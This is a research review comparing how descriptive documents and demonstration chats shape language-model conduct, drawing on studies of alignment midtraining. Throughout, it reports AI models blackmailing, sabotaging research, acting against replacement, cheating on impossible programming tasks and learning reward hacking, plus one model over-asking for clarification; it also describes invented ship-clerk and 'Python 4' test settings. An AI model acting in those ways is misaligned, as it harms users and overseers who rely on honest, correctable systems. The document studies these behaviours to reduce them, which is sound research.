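Loewe's rule needs one more quantity, the dose of documents that would reach the same misalignment rate without any demonstrations. If that dose is A, the rule's sum for the factor of 60 is

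1/60 + 41 million/A

The term 1/60 is the number of demonstrations in the mixture divided by the number that would be needed alone, so it doesn't depend on where on the curve the factor holds. The mixture is superadditive if A exceeds 41.7 million tokens, which depends almost entirely on whether the 41 million tokens of documents would have been enough without demonstrations. The sum is 0.52 if twice as many tokens would have been needed, and 0.02 if no amount of documents would have been enough.

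Li and colleagues say that documents alone fell well short of documents combined with nearly 10,000 demonstrations, which suggests a sum below 1. But a combination with only 1,250 demonstrations may have done less well. We also can't tell how far below 1 the sum is, because the experiment used only one amount of documents. Finding out would require training models on increasing amounts of documents without the demonstrations.

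### Documents and stories about Claude

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides part of such a curve for other models and documents. The researchers work with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and their documents discuss Anthropic's "constitution", which describes the character and conduct it wants Claude to have. After training a model on these documents, they fine-tuned it on a small set of general chat transcripts, which taught it to converse but were not meant to teach any particular conduct.

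Training on a large set of documents that emphasized fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 stories (roughly 30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. A story can describe a character's reasons as well as its actions, so part of this gain may come from demonstrations inside the documents.

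The blackmail rate was still falling when the documents reached 350 million tokens, over eight times the amount Li and colleagues used. This is one of the few measurements of how the effect of descriptions of good conduct changes with their amount, though the smaller sets differed somewhat in composition from the larger ones. There is no matching measurement for demonstrations given to the same starting model, so the result doesn't show how many demonstrations would have the same effect as a given amount of description.

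Kutasov and colleagues also rewrote documents as chats in which a user asked about the assistant's values or beliefs and the assistant replied with a lightly rephrased version of the document. Models trained on the original documents did better on tests of factual recall and made up less about the constitution. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, whose models learned facts better from question-and-answer pairs than from articles. One possible reason is that Kutasov and colleagues kept nearly the whole document as a single answer, whereas a short pair isolates one fact. Kutasov and colleagues suggest another reason, that a model trained to recite unfamiliar claims in a chat may learn that the assistant invents things. The experiment compares two formats for a description, since an assistant that tells a user it values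 honesty is describing its conduct, and the chat doesn't show it being honest when a lie would be useful.

### Advice that replaced near-copies of the test

The largest reduction in training data in *Teaching Claude Why* came from changing the demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues tested models for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. They had Claude write similar scenarios, in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the agent acted ethically. This reduced the average rate of misbehavior on the three tests only from 22% to 15%.

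The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction that encouraged the agent to reason about its values, and removed the instruction before training. Models trained on these responses misbehaved in about 3% of cases. The agent had made the right choice in both the new responses and the earlier ones. Expanding the new set to about 85 million tokens reduced the misbehavior rate to about 1%.

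Training on three million tokens of a different kind of conversation worked equally well. In these conversations, a user describes their own ethical dilemma, such as whether to let an automated system bypass human approval, and the assistant gives considered advice. The assistant faces no temptation and uses no tools. Yet the model trained on this advice also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct than the models trained on imitations of the test.

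This 28-fold saving is an exchange rate between two kinds of demonstration. Anyone measuring a rate between descriptions and demonstrations therefore has to specify which kind of demonstration they mean. A document that replaces one near-copy of the test might replace only a small part of an advice conversation. Advice conversations also share some of what makes documents useful, because the assistant explains the principles behind its recommendation.

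Even advice on the same subjects varied greatly in its value as training data. In the last step of the procedure, Claude was shown the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote each response. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases instead of 1%. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%. An experimenter who used the unrevised answers as demonstrations might therefore have mistaken their poor quality for evidence that documents are worth far more than demonstrations.

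These results are not enough to calculate how many document tokens match the 3 million tokens of advice, because the document experiments started from a base model and the advice experiments started from the finished Claude Sonnet 4. The tests also differed, with starting rates of misbehavior of 65% on one set and 22% on another.

### Whether the gains survive reinforcement learning

To test whether the benefits last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, then trained each further with reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behavior. One version had received only general fine-tuning. The other three had been trained on the constitution documents and then each on a different dataset: the same general data, high-quality conversations about avoiding harm, or conversations about the model's own values.

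The advantage of the documents and the better conversations persisted throughout, and Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the methods "stack", meaning that each addition brings a further improvement. The combined gain can still be smaller than the sum of the separate gains. None of the four versions had the high-quality conversations without the documents, so this comparison cannot show whether the documents made the conversations more effective. Models with and without the documents did go through reinforcement learning, so their effect on that stage can be tested. Kutasov and colleagues report a positive interaction there, but do not say what rule they used to identify it.

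### Gemini learned the traits before it showed them

A team at Google DeepMind used similar methods to train Gemini 3 Flash to have a list of positive traits. Its documents imitated forum threads, emails and research papers from a world in which Gemini already has the traits. The demonstrations were conversations in which the assistant shows the traits without mentioning the list.

The team tested the models in four kinds of situation unlike the training conversations. In one, the model played a therapist, and another model played a client who tried to get it to confirm delusions. Demonstrations improved the results in all four, to varying degrees. Documents improved the results in most of them and often added to the benefit of demonstrations. The team reports no interaction term, so it is unclear whether the combined benefit in those cases was greater than the sum of the separate benefits.

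Documents were much better than demonstrations at teaching the model to name the traits when asked about its principles. The team's early models could name the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. These findings are compatible, since recall may be necessary for good behavior but not sufficient. Measuring the exchange rate with questions about the traits would therefore favor documents much more than measuring it by behavior.

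The team spent weeks without getting positive results from documents, and many of its early models lost general abilities. It suspects that starting from a model without chat training helped, because document training then couldn't erase conversational skills. Many early documents also told the same story, in which someone criticizes Gemini and then realizes Gemini was right. The team began planning each document around a trait, how it would appear, and the reason for the action, and had a model criticize and rewrite the drafts. It did not test these changes separately, so it is not known which of them mattered.

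Demonstrations can go wrong in a similar way and teach a habit that no one intended. When the team included many conversations in which the assistant reasonably asks the user to clarify a vague request, the model began asking for clarification even of "What is 1+1?".

### A null result with 230,000 documents

The clearest negative result comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), which used documents from an earlier and apparently very successful experiment. In that experiment, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For one model, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AIs that behave well in high-stakes situations. The test offered a choice between two actions, one of them harmful but useful to an AI with goals of its own. The model trained with the added documents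 chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without them.

The documents closely matched the test because Tice and colleagues started from 2,671 of its questions and generated about 2,800 documents for each, describing AIs that face a similar situation and choose the good action. But the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions for which they had generated no documents, so the model did more than memorize answers. The effect was smaller but still large after the models trained on general conversations that included some safety examples. When the prompt also told the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% with the documents and 34% without.

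The timing of the documents mattered less than one might expect. A model trained on 500 million tokens of them at the very end of pretraining chose the harmful action in 15.2% of cases after fine-tuning. A model trained on about eleven times as many, spread over the whole of pretraining, did so in 13.2%. Because the models differ in both timing and amount, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of amount, but it suggests strongly diminishing returns from adding more documents.

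OpenAI trained a model similar in size to its o4-mini on 230,000 of these documents, about 340 million tokens. A second copy was trained on the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third received neither set. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

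On the two-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. On seven other tests in chat form, the model with good examples and the model with bad ones usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model without documents. When the models acted as agents, with opportunities to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible programming tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

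Surprisingly, documents about bad AIs improved the model's conduct. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made AI safety more prominent to the model, however the AIs in them behaved. Tice and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on documents about bad AIs was worse than the unmodified model before fine-tuning but better after it. Without a control set of this kind, an experimenter could attribute an effect to a description's content when only its topic caused it.

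The null result did not hold in OpenAI's version of the blackmail scenario, where the model with good examples behaved better than the model with bad ones, and both behaved considerably better than the model without documents. This is the only scenario that OpenAI shares with Kutasov and colleagues, and both groups found effects in the same direction.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Li and colleagues found a large effect and OpenAI a small one, even though OpenAI used eight times as many document tokens. A likely reason is what came after the documents. Li and colleagues followed them with demonstrations of the described conduct, whereas OpenAI used mathematics and code. If documents mainly change what a model learns from later demonstrations of good conduct, they should have little effect without those demonstrations. OpenAI's experiment would then be close to a test of documents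 alone, and it would not contradict a large interaction between documents and demonstrations.

That explanation doesn't easily account for the drop from 65% to 19% that Kutasov and colleagues found without any demonstrations of the constitution. But they did only a small amount of general fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI's models went through full training in reasoning. Enough unrelated training may wear away the effect of a description. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that 5,000 unrelated conversations were enough to remove the measurable advantage of their documents about animals.

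Whether later training rewards the conduct described in the documents also matters. Kutasov and colleagues' reinforcement learning did, but Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded the opposite in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly available reasoning model, on documents about a short constitution, then on demonstrations, then by reinforcement learning with a judge that checked answers against the constitution. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a model without the earlier training. After 120 steps, the two models' rates were about equal. Demonstrations can also conflict with the documents. In the main experiment of *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, a small share of conflicting demonstrations reversed the documents'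 effect.

The studies also differ in how closely the documents match the test. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation and tested agents that faced replacement. The five rules in Khursheed and colleagues' constitutions concerned harm, honesty, gaming evaluations, cheese and America. Their model learned the preferences for certain cheeses and for American companies almost perfectly, but it did no better than the original model on the test of agentic misalignment, and two of the three versions did somewhat worse. A description of general good conduct may be equivalent to many demonstrations or to none, depending on the test.

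The two groups also disagree about whether documents should explain the reasons for a rule. Li and colleagues compared a spec containing only rules with one that also explained the values behind them. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted a rule to excuse a harmful action in 20% of cases with the rules-only spec and 2% with the explanations. With a spec of the same length that gave more detailed rules instead, it did so in 12%. The training sets had equal numbers of tokens, so the differences came from content alone. Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between rules with and without reasons, but one of their reasons was that good conduct serves American interests, which has less to do with harm than Li and colleagues' explanations did. They also trained each version only once.

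Whether the starting model had chat training is a less convincing explanation. Google DeepMind had more success with a model that had none, while *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a failure with the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B. That model was trained on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that presented cheating on tests as helpful to developers and compatible with good values, but it still became more broadly misaligned when it later learned to cheat. However, Li and colleagues' Qwen models also had chat training before they were trained on documents, and combining documents with demonstrations worked very well on Qwen2.5.

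Some of the disagreement may come from details of training that no one has identified. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested an idea similar to the one in *Shallow Beliefs*. The researchers first trained a model with 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave badly only in a special mode, marked by an invented word. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice, with a system prompt that placed it in this mode. Outside the mode, the model gave harmful advice in 21% of answers, compared with 49% for a model with the same fine-tuning and system prompt but no such documents.

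The result did not hold up reliably in the 30-billion- and 550-billion-parameter models of the same family. A much simpler method also worked better on the 120-billion-parameter model. O'Brien and colleagues left out the documents and fine-tuned the model with 64 wordings of a system prompt that told it to give harmful advice. This reduced harmful advice in later conversations without the prompt more than the documents had.

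## An experiment that varies both doses

Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations but used only one amount of documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* comes closer to varying both. Its main experiment varied the documents from 1 million to 1 billion tokens and changed the demonstrations in a few coarse steps. The experiment used an invented setting where two motives lead to different choices.

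### Two ways to choose a crew

The model plays a clerk who assigns trading voyages to crews. Under the "Charter" motive, the clerk follows a rulebook that ignores price. A crew qualifies if its skill is at least the voyage's difficulty, it has made fewer than three voyages this week, and it has any specialty the voyage requires. The clerk chooses the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages this year, breaking ties by longest wait, then most deferrals this quarter, then lowest registry rank. Under the "Coin" motive, the clerk maximizes profit by choosing the crew with the lowest quote, since the payment for each voyage is fixed.

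In one demonstration, five crews bid for a voyage of difficulty 4. Kest has a skill of 5 and the others have 2 or 3, so only Kest qualifies under the Charter. Kest also quotes the lowest price, 405 coins, while the next lowest is 510. The assistant gives the voyage to Kest in a one-line answer. This demonstration is ambiguous because a clerk with either motive would make the same choice.

A program generated the voyages and prices, so the experimenters could also create cases where the two motives favor different crews. They tested the models on such cases. On average, the Charter's choice cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew.

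### Matched documents and three stages of training

One set of documents describes AI clerks who follow the Charter, and another describes AI clerks who maximize profit. A planning model chose each document's title, audience and summary without seeing either rule, and the formats came from a fixed list. A writing model then wrote each document twice, once for each motive, so the two sets differ in little else. About half the documents in each set work through a particular case, and the rest discuss the practice in general. Control models received the same total amount of text, all of it ordinary.

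The experimenters first midtrained a model on the documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. They then trained it on 100 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, and finally on 8,192 demonstrations of the ship task, each used twice.

The experiment used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion. The larger models received larger doses, up to 190 million tokens for the biggest Gemma and 1 billion for GLM (Charter documents only). These figures include repetition, so the 190 million tokens are 47.5 million tokens of text (about 47,000 documents) used four times. Almost every combination had a single training run, tested on 3,000 choices.

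### What 164 demonstrations changed

The table shows GLM's choices after 190 million tokens of documents. The first percentage in each cell is for the Charter's crew and the second is for the cheapest. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

| Demonstrations | Charter documents | No documents | Coin documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 8,192 ambiguous | 90% / 7% | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% |
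| 164 replaced, favoring Coin | 13% / 82% | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% |
| 164 replaced, favoring Charter | 92% / 5% | 77% / 9% | 38% / 46% |
| All 8,192 favoring Charter | 98% / 0% | 98% / 0% | 92% / 1% |

When every demonstration was ambiguous, the documents largely determined the model's motive. Replacing 2% of the demonstrations with ones that favored Coin cut the Charter-trained model's adherence to the Charter from 90% to 13%. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* describes a reversal in both directions, but the reversal toward the Charter was incomplete. After 164 demonstrations favoring the Charter, the Coin-trained model still chose the cheapest crew somewhat more often than the Charter's crew.

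The 2% figure makes the documents look more fragile than they were. The ambiguous demonstrations fit both motives, so only the 164 distinguished between them. "Choose the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192 demonstrations, while the Charter fits 8,028. An ideal reader would also conclude that this clerk cares about price, whatever the documents describe. In another run, 10% of the demonstrations favored each motive, so neither rule fit them all, and most of the documents' effect disappeared too.

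The change was hard to detect by questioning the model. With or without the 164 contrary demonstrations, the Charter-trained model knew the clauses about equally well, recited them when asked how it would choose a crew, and preferred following rules to maximizing profit when asked general questions. But when choosing a crew, the model trained on the contrary demonstrations followed the Charter much less often as the Charter's choice became more expensive, while the model trained without them kept following it at about the same rate.

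### How many tokens did it take?

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* gives three sizes for the 164 contrary demonstrations: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. Demonstrations ranged from 300 to 1,200 tokens, so 164 of them must contain at least 49,200, and 45,000 is too low. A total of 80,000 would mean an average of 488 tokens, which is plausible. A total of 180,000 would fit if the demonstrations averaged about 550 tokens and were counted twice, once for each pass.

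Dividing 190 million by 80,000 gives about 2,400 document tokens per demonstration token, but this counts the documents four times and the demonstrations once. Counting both the same way gives a different ratio, which also depends on whether prompts are included. During fine-tuning, the model learned to predict only the assistant's answers, which were about 2% of the text.

| What the count includes | Documents | Contrary demonstrations | Ratio |
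|---|---|---|---|
| Each text once | 47.5 million | 80,000 | 590 |
| Every reading of each text | 190 million | 160,000 | 1,200 |
| Only tokens the model learned to predict | 190 million | 3,200 | 59,000 |

### Overriding is not equivalence

None of these ratios measures how much of one kind of data is equivalent to how much of the other, because equivalent doses have to move the model in the same direction. When one kind is used to override the other, they push the model in opposite directions, and one can prevail even when the other has the larger effect alone.

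After training on ambiguous demonstrations alone, GLM made 0.67 Charter choices for every Coin choice. Adding the Charter documents multiplied this ratio by 19, to 12.9. Adding 164 demonstrations favoring the Charter, instead of the documents, multiplied it by 13, to 8.6. So the 190 million tokens of documents were equivalent to somewhat more than 164 demonstrations.

The documents were worth less when measured by how hard they were to override. In the model without documents, 164 demonstrations favoring Coin divided the ratio by 12. The same reduction would have left the Charter-trained model choosing the two kinds of crew about equally often, but the demonstrations divided its ratio by 81. The documents had a large effect when the demonstrations left the motive open, and a much smaller effect when the demonstrations made the motive clear.

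The training procedure also favored the demonstrations. They came last, after 100 million tokens of unrelated instructions, and had the same form as the test. The learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model, was ten times higher for demonstrations than for documents. Reversing the order might change which kind of data prevails without changing the effect of either kind alone.

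A second experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* used the documents and email-agent test from Li and colleagues, with nearly 10,000 demonstrations of good conduct, and replaced some of the answers with bad ones. With 2% bad answers, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions in 31% of tests when trained on the documents and 65% when not. The documents thus reduced harmful actions by 34 percentage points, almost as much as the 38 points without any bad answers. One likely reason is that the other 98% of demonstrations openly supported the documents, whereas in the ship task they were neutral.

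With the documents, misbehavior reached 67% when 20% of the answers were bad, so it took about 2,000 bad examples to do roughly what 200 did without the documents. That tenfold difference measures resistance to overriding, and it is not an exchange rate either. It is also imprecise, because 67% was the original model's rate and misbehavior was measured at only a few doses. Li and colleagues had reported a flatter curve, but theirs started at about 50% misbehavior with the documents and no bad answers. Another of their figures gives 5% for that condition, and the new runs and the released model both support the lower starting point.

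### The shape of the dose surface

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* presents the ship results as heatmaps, with documents along one axis and demonstrations along the other. The underlying numbers for the Gemma model with 27 billion parameters give its rate of choosing the Charter's crew:

| Documents | 164 demonstrations favor Coin | All ambiguous | 164 demonstrations favor Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
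| Coin, 190 million tokens | 3% | 12% | 78% |
| Coin, 50 million | 6% | 23% | 81% |
| Coin, 19 million | 2% | 30% | 74% |
| Coin, 5 million | 2% | 34% | 72% |
| None (four runs) | 4–10% | 26–43% | 79–85% |
| Charter, 5 million | 5% | 48% | 81% |
| Charter, 19 million | 6% | 46% | 88% |
| Charter, 50 million | 8% | 62% | 89% |
| Charter, 190 million | 5% | 75% | 91% |

Adding demonstrations changes the rate sharply at every document dose. In a model trained without documents, adding 164 demonstrations that favor the Charter raises the rate by 39 to 58 points. Adding documents changes the rate sharply only when the demonstrations are ambiguous. In that case, a 38-fold increase in Charter documents raises the rate by 27 points, or about 17 points for each tenfold increase. With 164 demonstrations favoring Coin, the same increase in documents has no effect.

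GLM responds more strongly to the documents than Gemma does. When the demonstrations are ambiguous, replacing the Coin documents with the Charter documents raises GLM's rate from 5% to 90%, as large a change as almost any the demonstrations produce. The conclusion that demonstrations matter more than the amount of documents therefore fits Gemma better than GLM. But more documents don't protect GLM against contrary demonstrations. With those demonstrations, increasing the Charter documents from 190 million to 1 billion tokens raises its rate only from 13% to 17%.

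Small differences in these tables mean little. The four Gemma runs without documents received different amounts of ordinary text and nothing about ships, but their results ranged from 26% to 43%. With 3,000 test choices, the sampling error is about one percentage point, so most of that spread must come from training.

The surface gives rough exchange rates between documents and demonstrations at a few points. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, 50 million tokens of Charter documents with ambiguous demonstrations gave a rate of 65%. Without documents, 164 demonstrations favoring the Charter gave about the same result, 65% to 73% in four runs. The 50 million tokens are about 12,500 documents, each used four times in training, so one demonstration was worth roughly 76 documents. In the 27-billion-parameter model, even 47,000 documents gave a lower rate than 164 demonstrations, so one demonstration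 was worth more than about 290 documents. In GLM, the same number of documents gave a higher rate than the demonstrations, so one demonstration was worth fewer than about 290 documents.

These rates hold for a model also trained on about 8,000 ambiguous demonstrations, which teach it the task. They don't apply to pure descriptions, since half the documents include a worked case. The experimenters tested no number of demonstrations between zero and 164, so their results don't show whether 20 would have been enough.

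### Do the two kinds of data reinforce each other?

The effect of the ambiguous demonstrations depended strongly on whether GLM had first been trained on the Charter documents. Before any demonstrations, GLM made 2.4 Charter choices per Coin choice with the documents and 2.3 without them, so the documents alone hardly changed the balance. The demonstrations lowered the ratio to 0.67 in the model without documents, a shift toward price, but raised it to 12.9 in the model trained on the documents.

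Part of this interaction comes from the model learning to do the task. Before the demonstrations, 57% of the answers from the model without documents were unreadable, and many others chose a crew that fit neither motive. A model that can't yet do the task shows little preference between motives. The demonstrations taught the task, and the documents determined which motive the model inferred from the demonstrations.

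Demonstrations that clearly favor the Charter are a better test of whether two kinds of evidence for the same motive reinforce each other. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma is the most useful model for this test because the experimenters also trained it on 50 million tokens of documents without worked cases. All four models below were also trained on the ambiguous demonstrations.

| Evidence for the Charter | Rate of choosing the Charter's crew |
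|---|---|
| Neither | 22% |
| Documents without worked cases | 37% |
| 164 demonstrations | 65% |
| Both | 80% |

Adding the separate gains of 15 and 43 points predicts exactly 80%, adding log-odds predicts 79%, and Bliss's rule predicts 72%. The combination is therefore additive on the first two scales and mildly superadditive on the third. Since runs of this model without documents varied by about 10 points, the data can't rule out a modest interaction in either direction.

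The smallest Gemma is a possible exception. It stayed near 10% under ambiguous demonstrations at every document dose, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* describes it as unaffected by midtraining. But with 50 million tokens of Charter documents and 164 demonstrations favoring the Charter, it reached 26%, compared with 12% with the documents alone and 11% with the demonstrations alone. This would be superadditive by any of the three rules, though the result comes from a single run.

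### Rules that no demonstration showed

Documents might be most useful where demonstrations are missing. The documents covered all seven of the Charter's clauses, but two of them, the weekly limit and the count of deferrals, did not decide the choice in any demonstration.

When all 8,192 demonstrations favored the Charter, models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly with or without documents. On the two missing clauses, documents raised adherence from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. More demonstrations of the same kind would probably not have closed this gap, since none of them depends on the missing clauses. The documents' equivalent dose is close to zero on the demonstrated clauses because adherence is already at its ceiling. On the missing clauses it may be undefined, because it's possible that no number of such demonstrations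 would match the documents' effect.

Even this gain depended partly on worked cases. The experimenters removed documents that worked through either missing clause and replaced them with the same number of tokens of general discussion. One pair consists of two company memos about ties. The worked memo compares four crews and awards the voyage to the one with the most deferrals, while the general memo explains the step and compares two crews' deferrals only as a brief illustration.

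*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reports that leaving out worked cases "reduced by a factor of 0.73" the gain in GLM, and by a factor of 0.35 in Gemma. The phrase is ambiguous. If 73% of GLM's gain remained, its adherence would be about 44%, and if 73% disappeared, it would be about 28%. For Gemma, the two readings give 30% and 33%. The gain is smaller without worked cases under either reading, but Gemma lost the larger share of its gain under the first and GLM under the second.

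The result is clearer for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. Removing the worked cases for every clause from the Charter documents, while keeping the documents at 50 million tokens, reduced its adherence after ambiguous demonstrations from 65% to 37%. The model without documents scored 22%, so about two thirds of the documents' effect disappeared. Removing worked cases from the Coin documents made little difference. The model chose the cheapest crew 81% of the time with them and 79% without. This may be because "take the lowest quote" is a familiar rule that needs no example, while the Charter has several tests and an order of precedence.

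### An invented version of Python

A second setting varied the number of demonstrations more usefully. Documents described Python 4, a fictitious version of the programming language. The demonstrations followed some of its rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons and stating how many bytes of memory a variable needs. Four others, such as writing AND in capitals, appeared only in the documents. The experimenters fine-tuned each model on zero, 256 or 1,024 examples, and nine in ten of these were Python 4 programs.

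Across the four demonstrated rules, GLM used the right form in 76% of tests after training on 200 million tokens of documents alone, and in 80% after training on the 256 examples alone. The two doses were roughly equivalent on average, but not for each rule. The memory rule is the most informative, because neither kind of data taught it well alone.

| Model and document tokens | Documents alone | 256 examples alone | Both | 1,024 examples alone | Both |
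|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B, 22 million | 8% | 18% | 34% | 5% | 41% |
| Gemma 31B, 56 million | 31% | 18% | 78% | 7% | 85% |
| GLM, 200 million | 31% | 18% | 62% | 9% | 66% |

Every combination exceeds both the sum of its parts and the prediction of Bliss's rule. The same is true of the models that received 40 million tokens of documents. A steep dose curve for demonstrations doesn't explain this, because quadrupling the examples without documents lowered the rate. This is the clearest evidence of superadditivity in the study, but each condition had one training run, and the result concerns one rule, selected here because the other three were often close to 100%. Perhaps the examples show a number of bytes without making clear how to choose it, and the documents explain how.

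The same mixture was superadditive for one rule but reduced the use of rules that appeared only in the documents. GLM used these rules in 75% of tests before fine-tuning, 68% after 256 examples and 50% after 1,024. In the smallest model, the rate fell from 48% to 9%. The examples came from problems whose solutions never used these rules, so they didn't contradict them, but training on the examples still weakened what the documents had taught.

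Counting correct programs would have hidden this, because as training increased, models solved more of the problems meant to require the undemonstrated rules. They nearly always used a workaround, such as multiplying matrices with nested lists instead of the new operator.

### Replacing demonstrations with rewards

The experimenters also tried reinforcement learning in place of the final fine-tuning on demonstrations. They needed a model that could already reason for this, so they midtrained the base version of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and added the resulting parameter changes to the public chat version.

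The researchers rewarded correct assignments on the ambiguous voyages, where both motives earn the reward. When the model answered without reasoning first, the Charter documents made only an 8-point difference, and models with and without them came to prefer the cheapest crew. The difference was larger after ordinary fine-tuning on the same voyages. It is given as 34% in the paper's text, but the results table lists rates of 40% and 20%, a difference of 20 points.

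Reinforcement learning strengthens choices the model already makes, which may explain the weaker effect. Before the final stage, this model slightly favored the cheapest crew, by 32% to 26%, even with the Charter documents. Nothing penalized that preference on ambiguous voyages. When the model reasoned first, the documents had a moderate effect that shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. In its reasoning, the model sometimes quoted Charter phrases it had seen only in the documents, then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

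The Python setting gave a somewhat better result for the undemonstrated rules. A 31-billion-parameter model prepared in the same way could not write Python 4 at first, so the experimenters fine-tuned it on 512 examples and then rewarded it for programs that ran correctly. Its use of the undemonstrated rules then rose instead of falling, but leveled off at about 20%, while its use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%.

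## Confounds, and a design that would settle the question

Nearly every comparison so far has varied something else along with the kind of data, such as the length of the texts or the stage of training. These differences bias the exchange rate, the number of descriptions that equals one demonstration. The measured rate is too low if they make descriptions look stronger than they are, and too high if they do the same for demonstrations.

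### Items, tokens and updates

Suppose 1,000 descriptive documents of 800 tokens each have the same effect as 1,000 demonstration chats. Each chat has a 300-token prompt, which the model only reads, and a 200-token reply, which it also learns to predict. One description equals one demonstration if we count examples. The ratio is 4 to 1 if we count the tokens the model learns to predict (800,000 in the documents and 200,000 in the chats), and 1.6 to 1 if we count all the tokens it reads (800,000 and 500,000).

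All three figures are correct, but they suit different purposes. The count matters when each item takes separate work, for instance because a person has to write or check it. The amount of compute depends on the tokens read, including prompts. Trained tokens measure how much text the model learns to produce.

The number of items and the number of tokens can also change when the content doesn't. If an editor cuts each of 1,000 documents into four pieces of 200 tokens, the same text becomes 4,000 items, and the rate by count rises from 1 to 4. If the documents were padded and 200 tokens would have worked as well, trimming them to that length lowers the ratio by trained tokens from 4 to 1. An experimenter should therefore report both items and tokens, and specify which tokens were counted.

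When documents are longer than chats, comparing equal numbers of each favors the documents. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment, for example, the documents had 27 times as many tokens as the chats. Comparing equal numbers of tokens favors the chats, because the model then sees more chats than documents. The simplest control is to write documents and chats of the same length, then repeat a few runs with longer documents.

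Cutting up existing documents to match lengths can itself change how much a model learns from them. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on short articles about an invented world, either whole or split into single sentences. Splitting consistently helped when the articles stated each fact in several ways, but sometimes hurt when they didn't. Splitting may help because a model learns little from a restatement it can already predict from the sentence before.

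The number of updates matters too. Training usually averages the loss over all the trained tokens in a batch before updating the model, so an item's influence depends on what else is in its batch. In the ship experiment of *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, each update on demonstrations used 32 of them, while each update on documents used 262,144 tokens, or about 260 documents. One demonstration's share of an update was therefore about eight times that of one document, which probably raised the exchange rate.

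Putting both kinds of data in the same batches removes this difference but introduces another, because an 800-token document then counts four times as much toward the loss as a 200-token reply. The experimenter can avoid that by averaging the loss over the tokens in each item before averaging across items.

### What the model learns to predict

Models usually learn from every token of a document but only from the assistant's replies in a chat. Slocum and colleagues tested how much this matters by using synthetic chats to implant false facts. In one chat, the assistant says that professionals bake cakes at 450 °F. Chats worked less well than documents when the model learned only from the replies, and about as well when it also learned from the users' questions. Training only on replies may therefore put demonstrations at a disadvantage and make the exchange rate too low.

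The same is less clearly true of behaviors. A question about baking temperatures is at least on the same subject as the implanted fact, but a question about the length of a marathon doesn't mention the assistant's habit of answering in kilometres.

*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 525 models, trained using 35 weightings of prompt and reply tokens for each of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The usual weighting, which ignores the prompt and gives the reply full weight, never had the best average score. Giving both full weight was best in only one combination. The best weighting beat the usual one by 6.55% on average. That gain is probably inflated, since the best of 35 settings would beat a fixed one partly by luck.

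Earlier work that Chatterjee and colleagues discuss found that learning from prompts helps mainly when prompts are long and replies short, or when there are few examples. The demonstrations in the ship experiment had very long prompts and very short replies. A control that takes little compute would be to train on two or three doses of demonstrations, with and without learning from the prompts, and see whether the dose curve shifts.

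### What the texts contain

A document that quotes the assistant following a rule adds a demonstration to the descriptions, which makes the rate too low. The ship experiment showed that worked cases can account for much of the documents' effect. Even the general discussion that replaced those cases was not pure description, because the instructions for writing and checking it allowed brief illustrations. A stricter filter would remove every passage in which the assistant's output shows the behavior, and the experimenter would report how much the filter had missed.

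Demonstrations can also contain descriptions if the assistant states the rule it is following. This seems to matter less. When the experimenters added sign-offs to the demonstrations saying that the clerk had acted under the Charter, the model's choices changed little.

Documents often explain why the assistant behaves as it does, while a demonstration may be a one-line answer. If much of the documents' effect comes from the explanation, the exchange rate will be too low for a reason unrelated to the difference between describing and showing. Researchers can control for this by writing both kinds of data with and without reasons, at equal length, and comparing documents that give reasons with demonstrations that give reasons, and those without with those without. This gives two exchange rates, which may differ.

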